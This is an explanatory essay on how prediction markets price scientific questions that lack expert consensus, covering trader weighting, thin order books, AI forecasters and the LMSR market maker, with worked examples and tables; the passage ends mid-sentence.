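# Prediction markets on questions without expert consensus: thin trading, uninformed traders and comparison with experts

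## What a market price means and what "no expert consensus" covers

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. People commonly quote a contract's price as the probability of the event. In late November 2026, the real-money price on a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50% in a week. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributed the jump to overreaction.

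P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. A different problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved that week, but P versus NP remained unsolved. Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026) reported that most researchers still believed P does not equal NP.

The idea behind these markets goes back at least to 1945, when the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine knowledge scattered among many people better than a central planner can. In 2007 Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars signed a statement that prediction markets could improve public and private decisions. Asterisk (2026) recounts this history. Intrade, an early site for election betting, went out of business, and according to *Prediction Markets Redux* the field lost favour in 2016, after prices had favoured the wrong outcome on both Brexit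 and Donald Trump. Trading has since returned on a much larger scale. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, put the combined volume of the two leading platforms at $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July.

### Contracts and prices

In a market on whether an experiment will replicate, a Yes contract pays $1 if it does and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. People read a Yes price of 40 cents as a 40% chance of replication, using the convention described in Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026).

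Someone who thinks the true chance is 55% expects a Yes contract that costs 40 cents to pay 55 cents on average, so Yes looks worth buying. Someone who thinks the chance is 25% can buy No for 60 cents and expect 75. Buying Yes pushes the Yes price up and buying No pushes it down, so the price settles where the two balance. One Yes and one No together always pay exactly $1, so their prices add up to about $1. The exchange doesn't have to fund the payout, because one buyer puts in 40 cents, the other puts in 60, and the winner gets the dollar.

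This makes 40% an estimate, though not necessarily a good one. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* in January 2026 that several thousand people had put $6 million into a political contract and had probably arrived at the most accurate probability that existing knowledge allowed. Richard Borghesi, who researches prediction markets at the University of South Florida, was more cautious about scientific questions, arguing in Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* that prices are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. The two views are compatible, because existing knowledge can only get into a price if somebody who has it trades or if traders can look it up.

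One of the two common ways to trade is on an order book, where people post the prices at which they will buy or sell and a trade happens when two offers match. If the highest offer to buy is 38 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 44, the usual practice, according to Asterisk, is to take the midpoint, here 41%, though nobody may have traded at that price. Kalshi, which runs an order book, describes itself as a neutral exchange with no stake in the outcome and earns its money from transactions. It rewards some trading firms for continuously offering both to buy and to sell, at a minimum size and within a maximum gap between the two prices, but only on designated contracts during specified hours. Other contracts depend on whatever offers traders post without this incentive.

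The alternative is an automated market maker, a formula that takes the place of the other trader. It always quotes prices for Yes and No, raising the price of Yes a little after each purchase of Yes and lowering it after each purchase of No. The best-known such formula is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Traders don't have to wait for a counterpart, so a question that interests only three people can still have a price. However, someone has to cover any losses the formula makes, in money or points.

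### The platforms, and how little of the trading is science

Discussions of scientific forecasts often mention four platforms: Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US federal agency, regulates Kalshi and Polymarket's smaller American branch, but not Polymarket's main international site. Kalshi's staff decide which contracts pay out, while Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency. Manifold is a play-money market where people trade points they cannot exchange for cash, and any user can open a question. Metaculus users submit a probability or a date and the site pools their answers; there is no trading, so it is not a market. News reports often present a Metaculus forecast and a Kalshi price as the same sort of number, although only the Kalshi price comes from people trading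 with real money.

Very little of that money goes to science. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Volume* (2026) counted $114.8 billion of contracts traded on Kalshi between 20 October and 18 November 2026. It has no science category, and the nearest one, Tech, came to $20 million, or about 0.02% of the total. Weather came to $104 million and Health to $84,000. The period ended two days before the Riemann proof became public, so these figures reflect ordinary trading rather than the rush that followed.

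These figures are all face values, which count a contract bought for 10 cents as $1; traders paid $25.4 billion. An earlier count in DeFi Rate's *New Report* put technology and science together at $123 million a month on Kalshi and Polymarket combined, after growth of 1,637% in a year.

Most of the rest is sport, though how much depends on whether "combos", which bundle several outcomes into one bet, count as sport. *Is Sports Now Only 70% Of Kalshi's Volume?* reports that single sports contracts made up 61% of Kalshi's volume in the thirty days to 12 May 2026 and combos 26%. Since the overwhelming majority of combos are on sport, it puts sport's share nearer 87%. A month later, SGI Europe put the share at 53% without combos and 85.2% with them. In the October and November count, sport had $18.0 billion, and subtracting every listed category from the total leaves roughly $80 billion for combos,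 which again puts the two together at about 85%. Polymarket is more varied, with sport making up 39% of its volume since July 2024 and politics 32%, according to Pew Research Center.

Kalshi tried something closer to what the scholars of 2007 had in mind. When it opened in July 2021, it ran weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccination. They averaged $8,000 each, which is too little to be credible, according to Asterisk. One was on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in the week ending 28 December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved Yes.

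### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

One outcome cannot show whether that 3% was a mistake, because events with a true chance of 3% do happen, about three times in a hundred. Judging whether a market's prices are accurate takes a batch of them. Suppose five published findings go to a replication test, two of them replicate, and three different markets had priced all five beforehand.

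| Finding | Replicated? | Flat market | Sharp market | Timid market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| C | No | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| D | No | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| E | No | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 40% | 18% |
| Brier score | | 0.24 | 0.068 | 0.202 |

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so about 40% of the events priced at 40% should happen. The flat market is perfectly calibrated, since it priced five findings at 40% and two of them replicated, but its identical prices don't help anyone decide which findings to trust.

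It lacks discrimination, which is how far forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The timid market discriminates well, since every finding that replicated had a higher price than every finding that failed. But it is poorly calibrated, because its prices average 18% while 40% of the findings replicated.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. Outcomes are written as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. The flat market has two gaps of 0.6 and three of 0.4, so its score is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24. This is only slightly better than answering 50% to every question, which always scores 0.25. The timid market is biased but still scores better than the flat one. A reader who knew about the bias could also correct for it, but no correction would separate finding A from finding E in the flat market,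 where both stand at 40%.

Five forecasts are far too few for a real test, which sorts hundreds or thousands of contracts by price and counts how many in each group paid out. The tester also has to choose when to record prices, because they keep changing; Asterisk used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy, so Asterisk declined to rank platforms whose questions hardly overlap. None of this helps directly with P versus NP, because it is a single event and a price of 50% will score 0.25 whichever way it is resolved. Any trust in the market price has to come from how accurate similar prices have been and from what the traders could have known.

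### Four kinds of missing consensus

"No expert consensus" can describe quite different states of knowledge, and a price can add something different in each.

Experts may disagree about the truth, as they do on P versus NP, although most researchers believe that P ≠ NP. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that would imply P ≠ NP. According to Raw Story, the MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams responded that computer scientists should take P = NP a little more seriously than before. A market on the answer could in principle weigh arguments held by different people, as Hayek described. But only a proof can settle the question, and people may disagree about whether an alleged proof is correct. In a Manifold market on one claimed proof that P ≠ NP, a trader pointed out that a journal had published it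 with comments from seven experts, and another replied that basically everyone else thought it was false.

Experts may also agree on what is true but have no shared view of when anyone will show it. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, and a day later the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it. Just before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was about 2035, and as late as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters there do not keep their numbers up to date, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, called the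 news a huge surprise, even though OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, six weeks earlier. Knowing number theory did not help much in predicting the date, which depended on how fast the AI systems were improving.

Markets handle such "when" questions with a ladder of contracts, one for each deadline. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* shows Kalshi's ladder for the million-dollar prizes that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for solving P versus NP, the Riemann hypothesis and other problems. The listed prices are 3% before 2027, 13% before 2028, 33% before 2029, 38% before 2030 and 58% before 2035. Subtracting each price from the next gives the implied chance for each period: 10% for 2027, 20% for 2028, 5% for 2029, 20% for the five years after that, and 42% for later or never. There is no obvious mathematical reason for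 2028 to be four times as likely as 2029. The contracts pay when the institute announces an award, so a correct proof alone does not trigger payment.

On other questions, experts agree that nobody knows the answer. One Polymarket contract pays if a quantum computer derives the private key to an existing Bitcoin address. Scientific American reported its price as 3% for the end of 2026 and 16% for the end of 2027. Chloe Martindale, who researches post-quantum cryptography at the University of Bristol, said the breakthrough needed to overcome the main obstacles could come this year or in 30 years. Traders cannot pool knowledge that no specialist has, but some prices can still be more reasonable than others. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the market's dates were probably too optimistic, though he acknowledged that some specialists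 expect the feat within a few years.

Finally, experts may agree without traders knowing it. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in early May 2026, Polymarket's price on the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year reached 19%. Vaithi Arumugaswami, an infectious-disease researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low". By 1 June the price had fallen to 5%, with about $14 million traded, far more than in a neglected $8,000 market. Money alone had not made the price reflect the epidemiologists' view at the start. The Harvard epidemiologist Bill Hanage read the price as a measure of how the public feels.

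Prices on climate contracts were closer to an expert's estimate. Polymarket prices implied a 34% chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, and Kalshi prices implied 32%. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather projected 28%. The estimates were probably close because temperature records are public and updated throughout the year, so traders can follow the evidence without being climatologists.

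The contract on P versus NP before 2028 has something of all four. It concerns a date, so a price over 50% does not imply a chance over 50% that P equals NP. The most useful knowledge about that date was what unreleased AI models could already do, and probably only a small number of people inside AI companies had it. Patrick McKenzie, the technology writer whose post about the price Mowshowitz quotes, said he didn't trade partly because his private sources were no better than the marginal buyer's. Neither he nor anyone else outside those companies could tell from the price how good the buyer's sources were.

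## How opinions become a price when few traders know the subject

A price of 40% can come from a hundred traders who all believe the probability is 40%, or from sixty who believe it is 10% and forty who believe it is 85%. Nobody can tell which from the price alone, and the difference matters a good deal if the forty are specialists. How much a specialist's opinion affects the price depends largely on how much money is bet on it.

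### Two models of the price

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, start from traders with logarithmic utility, for whom doubling their money is exactly as good as halving it is bad. Such traders bet more when the price looks further off to them, but they never stake everything unless they are certain. Take a trader with w dollars who believes the chance of the event is q and faces a price p. Buying x Yes contracts leaves the trader with w + x(1 − p) dollars if the event happens and w − xp if it doesn't, so the trader picks the x that maximises

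q × log(w + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) × log(w − xp)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

A negative x means buying No. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so the x's of all the traders add up to zero. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

p = (sum of w × q) / (sum of w)

The price is therefore the average belief, with each person counted in proportion to their money.

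Suppose that 95 lay traders and five specialists bet on whether a disputed finding will replicate, and everyone has $100. The lay traders believe the chance is 40% and the specialists believe it is 5%. The price is (95 × 40% + 5 × 5%) / 100, or about 38%. By the formula, each specialist puts $87 on No and each lay trader puts less than $3 on Yes, yet the price is less than two points below the lay traders' 40%. If each specialist had $1,000, the price would be about 28%, still closer to the lay traders' estimate than to the specialists'. For the price to fall to 10%, each specialist would need $11,400, and the five together would then have six times as much money as all the lay traders.

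Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed instead that traders care only about their expected winnings. Such traders stake their whole budget on Yes if the price is even slightly below the probability they believe, and on No if it is even slightly above. At a Yes price of p dollars, a dollar buys 1/p Yes contracts or 1/(1 − p) No contracts. The number of Yes and No contracts must match, so the share of the money on Yes must equal p. If everyone has the same budget, a price of 33 cents means that a third of the traders believe the chance is above 33% and two thirds believe it is below.

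That determines what share of people have beliefs above or below the price, but not how far their beliefs are from it. The average belief is lowest if the people above the price are only just above it and everyone else believes the chance is zero, which gives p × p, or p². It is highest if the people above the price are certain the event will happen and everyone else is only just below the price, which gives p × 1 + (1 − p) × p, or 2p − p². The average belief could be anything from 0.25% to 9.75% at a price of 5%, and anything from 25% to 75% at a price of 50%.

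The specialists in the replication example also find it harder to move the price when traders are risk-neutral. The price stays at 40% as long as the lay traders have at least 40% of the money, because at that price they are indifferent between Yes and No and will take the other side of the specialists' trades.

| Money per specialist | Specialists' share of all money | Price, logarithmic utility | Price, risk-neutral |
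|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5% | 38% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 34% | 28% | 40% |
| $11,400 | 86% | 10% | 14% |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz, replying to an early draft of Manski's paper, called his case a "worst-case scenario". They tried other attitudes to risk and found that the price was typically within a percentage point of the average belief when beliefs spanned ten points. They also compared market prices on football games with 1.4 million probability estimates from a forecasting contest, and the prices were close to the contestants' average. But the gap between price and average belief grew as beliefs spread out, and prices near 0 or 1 were less reliable. Opinions on a disputed finding may split into one camp at 5% and another at 40%, a wider division than is usual among football fans.

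Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) dismissed the issue as something of a red herring, since defenders of prediction markets claim that the price predicts the event, not that it matches the average belief. That is fair, but if the specialists are right, the replication market's price of 38% is a poor forecast, even though it is an excellent summary of what the traders believe.

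### The marginal-trader claim

Many economists reply that the average trader doesn't matter, because a few well-informed people at the margin set the price. The classic evidence comes from the University of Iowa's market on the 1988 presidential election, where shares paid out in proportion to each candidate's vote. Its 192 traders, all from the university, invested a total of $4,967. Many were partisan. After the third debate, 80% of Michael Dukakis's supporters thought he had done better than George Bush, compared with only 22% of Bush's supporters. On average, traders bought their own candidate's shares and sold the opponent's. Yet the market's forecast of Bush's winning margin was off by less than one percentage point.

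Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, credited 22 "marginal traders" for the market's accuracy. These were people who, on at least three days in the last three weeks, had either left an offer within two cents of the market price or had an offer accepted by somebody else. The study excluded one person who met this definition by selling everything to buy worthless Jesse Jackson shares as a message to Jackson. The 22 had invested an average of $56 each, compared with $21 for the other traders, and showed no significant bias towards their own candidate. Their median return was 9.6%, compared with zero for everyone else.

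By these figures, the 22 had about a quarter of the money in the market, and they could trade with the same money repeatedly. They could buy Dukakis shares from Bush supporters, sell them to Dukakis supporters at a higher price and do the same again the next day. This works only when people err in both directions. In the replication example, the lay traders all err the same way, so a specialist who buys No cannot resell it at a profit until lay opinion changes, and the money stays in the contract.

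Forsythe and colleagues had shown that unbiased traders were present and made money, but not that they set the price. Forsythe (1999), with other colleagues, acknowledged that they had no direct test of this. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) introduced a method for identifying traders whose purchases add information to the price, and found that the remaining traders, as a group, moved it no more usefully than noise would. Gomez-Cram, in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, describes a study of 1.7 million Polymarket accounts in which about 3% made steady profits and accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the outcome. The study covered 98,906 events, according to The Jerusalem Post.

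*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised trades that Kalshi supplied from the 2024 American election. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns. People with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. The paper also reports that Kalshi forecast the national race better than the poll-based models did. This is weaker evidence for the marginal-trader claim than the trading records are, because it comes from a single race that Trump won, which favoured any forecaster who had given him a higher chance.

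The claim holds only if somebody knows more than the price reflects, and on some scientific questions, such as the date of a breakthrough in quantum computing, nobody does. In *Everything you wanted to know about prediction markets, with Rajiv Sethi*, Morris (2026) similarly concluded from a conversation with Sethi, an economist who studies prediction markets, that these markets cannot forecast very accurately when information is sparse.

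People who know something must also be free to trade and care enough to do it. Some have employers who forbid it. Others aren't interested, as happened when the Iowa group opened a market on the 1990 Senate race in Illinois. The university had plenty of students from Illinois, but hardly anyone traded and the forecast was poor. Kalshi's 2024 contracts on 24 seats in the House of Representatives also drew little trading, under $250,000 in total. Their Brier score was 0.241, little better than answering 50% every time, while the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192.

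Finally, informed traders need enough capital. PredictIt, an American exchange, limited each person to $850 per contract. On its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36%. Crane and Strumpf think the limit kept profit-seeking traders from taking positions large enough to set the price.

It is less clear whether the traders with the most money are also the best informed. The economist Christoph Siemroth argues that they should be, since someone with more to invest gains more from research. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that accurate traders may get richer over time, but this requires many settled contracts, which markets on famous conjectures don't provide. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), however, found that larger positions in Kalshi's political markets went with prices further from the truth. About 15% of the contracts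 came from 0.15% of trades. The link between position size and error was much weaker in sport and on Polymarket. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2014) found that among 6,300 Intrade accounts in 2012, some exploited price differences and held positions only briefly, while others built up large bets on one candidate.

### Why informed traders need uninformed ones

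A specialist with plenty of money still needs someone to bet against. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions nobody will agree to bet. Their no-trade theorem assumes that traders hope to win and have no other reason to trade, such as a need for insurance. It also assumes that they agree on how to interpret evidence, and that each knows the others are rational, knows that the others know this, and so on. Private information then never leads to a trade that leaves anyone better off, because the other person's willingness to bet is evidence against taking the bet.

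In one example, two people consider an even $1 bet on an event. The world is in one of five states, and each person gets a clue that rules out some of them but doesn't always identify the true one.

| State | Probability of state | Chance of event in that state | Clue for the person betting on it | Clue for the person betting against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
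| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true state is 3. The person betting on the event knows that the state is 3 or 4, which makes the event two-thirds likely. The person betting against it knows that the state is 2 or 3, which makes the event one-third likely. Both think the bet is a good one, and they will make it if they reason no further.

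If they do reason further, the bet stops being attractive. In state 1 the person betting against the event knows the state and refuses. So if the other person has the clue "1 or 2" and the bet is accepted, the state must be 2, where the event has only a 25% chance. That person should therefore refuse too. The same argument from the other end rules out a bet on the clue "4 or 5". The bet can now go ahead only in state 3, where the chance is exactly 50% and neither side gains anything, so anyone who dislikes risk at all will decline. Milgrom and Stokey note that a colleague called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about not wanting to join any club that would accept him as a member.

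Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes the question of how information gets into prices "if informed traders do not trade". In Milgrom and Stokey's model, prices can adjust to reveal everyone's information without any trade. Uneasy Money objects that this assumes traders can already work out the right price, so it doesn't explain how the market finds it.

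Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that when information takes money or effort to acquire, prices cannot reflect all of it. If they did, nobody could profit from doing research, so people would stop, and prices would no longer reflect what research could find. This is known as the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, and it implies that prices have to stay somewhat wrong for traders to have a reason to correct them.

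Real markets overcome both problems through noise traders, who trade for fun, out of loyalty or because they overrate what they know. Their losses pay for the specialists' research. If the true chance of replication is 5%, each specialist with $100 in the earlier example can expect to make about $47. With $1,000 each, they can expect about $261, which is 26 cents per dollar instead of 47, because their own trading moves the price closer to 5%. Lay traders distort the price, but their money is also the only reward for correcting it. Without them, the five specialists would agree on a price of 5% and have nobody to trade with. Even with them, $47 is a small reward for a specialist who would need two days of reading to reach the 5% estimate.

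Disputed questions can also produce trade because experts often disagree about what the evidence means, whereas the no-trade theorem assumes that people agree. Two complexity theorists who have read the same papers can disagree about when anyone will settle P versus NP, and each can expect to profit by betting against the other. The price will then reflect how much money each is willing to risk, which may have little to do with who is right.

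### When nobody is informed

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also describe a market in which everyone holds the same belief and trades only for excitement. The price settles at that belief. If fans mostly bet on one side, the price stays there only if other people take the opposite side. Such a market can be busy and have a steady price, but the price reflects only what people believed before the market opened.

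Traders without special knowledge usually differ a little, and averaging their guesses cancels some of the errors. How much depends on whether the errors are independent. If n traders all have typical errors of size s, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is r, the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 100 traders make independent errors, the typical error of their average is a tenth of a single trader's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, it is 46% of a single trader's, and a million more traders would only reduce it to 45%. People who have all read the same news story about a claimed proof share its mistakes, so adding more of them does not remove those mistakes from the average.

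AI systems could make this worse if many traders consult the same few models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 settled Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range among people that Spiro gives as 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, averaging three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% at a correlation of 0.2. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of Yes.

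Some of that correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two people who answer 50% to every question would then have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither has influenced the other. The human range also comes from separate research, so the comparison is rough. Spiro then looked at 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT to see whether the models' biases had spread to Metaculus users. The users' forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence.

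### Do AI forecasters add anything to the price?

An AI system could be the informed trader a neglected market lacks if it trades on its own research, but it adds nothing if it just repeats the market price. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, gives some idea of which is more common, because it shows entrants a recent price before they answer. (Some of its "market" questions come from Metaculus, which has no trading.) *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 entries as of 11 August 2026 did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests.

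The comparison was slightly unfair to the entrants, since the benchmark scores them against a price ten days newer than the one they saw. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price. The two that came closest to beating the market were an AI system called Cassi and the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

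ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the market price. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to the price made the forecasts less accurate.

AI could still improve the price on a specialised question. About half of ForecastBench's market questions already had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement, and entrants did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. AI also reduces the time and effort needed to read a technical literature, so a specialist needs less reward to become informed. This would help most on questions where the evidence is public but few traders have read it, which the ForecastBench results don't report separately.

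### Real money and play money

In the models above, money only sets how much weight each person's opinion gets, and points could set that weight too. In a play-money market everyone starts with the same number of points, so a trader can gain influence only by being right, or lucky, on earlier questions. Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has sold forecasts from such markets for 25 years, thinks this makes them better than real-money markets, where a rich newcomer can move the price immediately.

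In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) recalls winning a bottle of wine in a bet with Justin Wolfers, who had argued that prediction markets needed real money. They compared Servan-Schreiber's play-money site, NewsFutures, with the real-money exchange TradeSports over a season of more than 200 American football games, and entered both sets of prices in a contest with nearly 2,000 individual forecasters. Servan-Schreiber reports that play money finished sixth and real money eighth. Wolfers and Zitzewitz put them seventh and ninth, and describe the two markets as roughly equal in accuracy.

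Servan-Schreiber concluded that money "did not matter at all". A football season can't support so broad a conclusion, because team records and injury reports are free and many fans study them for pleasure. Servan-Schreiber's later site, Hypermind, was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than the British exchange Betfair on Brexit, Trump's nomination and election, and Emmanuel Macron's victory in France. But this comparison covers only four events, and Hypermind also pays $5,000 a year in cash prizes.

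Crane and Strumpf's results suggest the opposite. In their data, the traders with the most at stake were the least swayed by politics, and in 2024 PredictIt, which had a cap, scored worse than the exchanges without one. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of money, because the platforms also differ in their users and rules. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that the trading mechanism also affects accuracy, with markets using Hanson's LMSR formula more accurate than order books, especially on questions with little activity.

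Points are probably enough when people already know the answer or enjoy working it out, but they are a poor way to get someone to spend a week checking a disputed result. Organizers can instead recruit people who already have the knowledge. A year before COVID-19, Hypermind and Johns Hopkins University brought together 500 public-health professionals to forecast disease outbreaks for a few thousand dollars in prizes. They gave probabilities rather than trading, and according to the project's leader, they typically predicted outcomes about three weeks ahead. Most real-money contracts on science involve no such recruitment, and those with only a few thousand dollars at stake pay specialists little more than points would.

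## How thin trading distorts a price

A specialist with money and a sound estimate can only trade against the offers other people have posted. In a thin market, those offers are few and small, so an order worth less than $100 can move the price by ten points. The new price may then last for weeks because nobody finds it worth correcting.

### Spread, depth and the number on the screen

The highest offer to buy on an order book is called the bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the ask. The gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Depth is the amount people can trade at or near those prices. Suppose these are all the offers for a Yes contract:

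| Offers to buy Yes | Offers to sell Yes |
|---|---|
| 30 contracts at 51 cents | 40 contracts at 60 cents |
| 60 contracts at 45 cents | 50 contracts at 65 cents |
| 100 contracts at 30 cents | 100 contracts at 75 cents |

A buyer who wants 90 contracts immediately takes the 40 offered at 60 cents and the 50 offered at 65 cents, paying $56.50 in total. The cheapest remaining offer is 75 cents, so the midpoint between bid and ask rises from 55.5 cents to 63. This rise is the order's price impact, and it doesn't depend on how much the buyer knows about the subject.

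A website could now show the probability as 65% (the last trade), 63% (the midpoint) or 75% (the ask). Polymarket shows the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it shows the last traded price. Under that rule, spending $56.50 would raise the displayed probability from 55.5% to 65%. The displayed probability could also change without any trade. If the person selling at 60 cents had cancelled the order, the spread would have grown from 9 cents to 14, and the site would have switched to the last traded price, however old it was.

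The spread also keeps some opinions out of the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 57% would expect to lose money by buying at 60 cents or selling at 51. That person can offer to buy at 55 cents, but then has to wait for a seller, who may appear only after news that makes the event less likely.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) measured spreads in 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. The median spread was 4% of the price, or about 2 cents, for contracts priced between 40 and 60 cents, and 18% for contracts below 10 cents. On a 5-cent contract, 18% is less than a cent, but a trader who bought at the ask and immediately sold at the bid would lose about a sixth of their money. The contract on P versus NP before 2028 was priced below 10 cents until its November jump.

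In Dubach's sample, only about 14% of the contracts on offer at the ten best prices were at the best one, so large orders quickly ran into worse prices. The typical market had the equivalent of 32 equally active market makers, but one to three accounts dominated some thin or niche markets. When one of those accounts stops trading, most of the contracts on offer can disappear. Markets on neglected scientific questions are probably thinner than these figures suggest, because the sample consisted of the 100 busiest markets and 500 others with at least 100 trades each, and 82% of the markets were on cryptocurrency or sport.

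### Kalshi's FrontierMath contracts

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a computer program can check. By March 2026 Kalshi had listed three contracts on whether AI would solve at least one of them, with deadlines of 1 July 2026, 1 October 2026 and 1 January 2027. The rules reproduced in ClearMarket's *Will AI solve another Frontier Math Problem by December 31, 2025?* (2026) excluded a hypergraph problem that AI had already solved.

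In April, one price tracker showed a bid of 51 cents and an ask of 60 for the July contract, on about $119 of trading. A journalist could have reported this as a 55% chance. The evidence for that number was these two offers, and a single market maker may have posted both. Neither price showed how many contracts were available or whether any trader had looked at the problems.

By late June the contract cost about 7 cents, but the April price may still have been right. If a solution is equally likely to arrive in any week, a contract worth 55 cents eleven weeks before its deadline is worth only 7 cents with one week left and no solution. On 12 August, six weeks after the deadline, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with solving one of the problems, finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668.

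PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded the prices of all three contracts on 27 March, and ClearMarket recorded them again on 3 June, along with the total traded by then.

| Deadline | Price, 27 March | Price, 3 June | Traded by 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 40% | 35% | $9,000 |
| 1 October 2026 | 71% | 72% | $6,100 |
| 1 January 2027 | 73% | 77% | $5,800 |

The March prices implied a 31% chance that the first new solution would come between July and September, but only a 2% chance that it would come between October and December. If AI had solved nothing by the end of June, its chance of a solution in the next three months would be more than 50%, but if it had still solved nothing by the end of September, that chance would drop to about 7%. It is hard to think of a mathematical reason for such a large drop.

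A trader who noticed this could have bought the January contract and bet against the October one. But each contract had a spread of several cents, which would have used up much of the expected profit.

### A market maker that follows a formula

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) identified two problems with ordinary prediction markets: trading is thin, and taking part is often irrational. Hanson proposed that a sponsor cover the losses of an automated market maker, which gives informed people a reason to trade even when there are no noise traders to bet against.

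Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, develops the formula, the LMSR. Let y be the number of Yes contracts the market maker has sold and n the number of No contracts. The formula keeps a running total

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. Traders pay whatever their purchase adds to C. The price of Yes at any moment is the rate at which C rises as y rises:

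p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

When traders have bought equal numbers of Yes and No contracts, the price is 50%. The parameter b sets the market's depth, so doubling b doubles the number of contracts it takes to move the price from one level to another.

It also caps the sponsor's loss. C starts at b × ln 2, so at any point traders have paid in a total of C − b × ln 2. If the event happens, the market maker must pay out y dollars. C is always larger than y, because the sum inside the logarithm is larger than e^(y/b), so the sponsor loses less than b × ln 2. The same reasoning applies if the event doesn't happen. With b = $100, the sponsor can lose at most about $69.

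That limit applies to a market that opens at 50%. Hanson shows that sponsors minimise their expected loss by opening at their own estimate. If a sponsor opens at 5% and that estimate is correct, the expected loss is no more than about $20, although the loss could reach $300 if the event happens.

Now suppose that the price is 5% and a trader who has misread a press release buys Yes until it reaches 50%. As *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) sets out, raising the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

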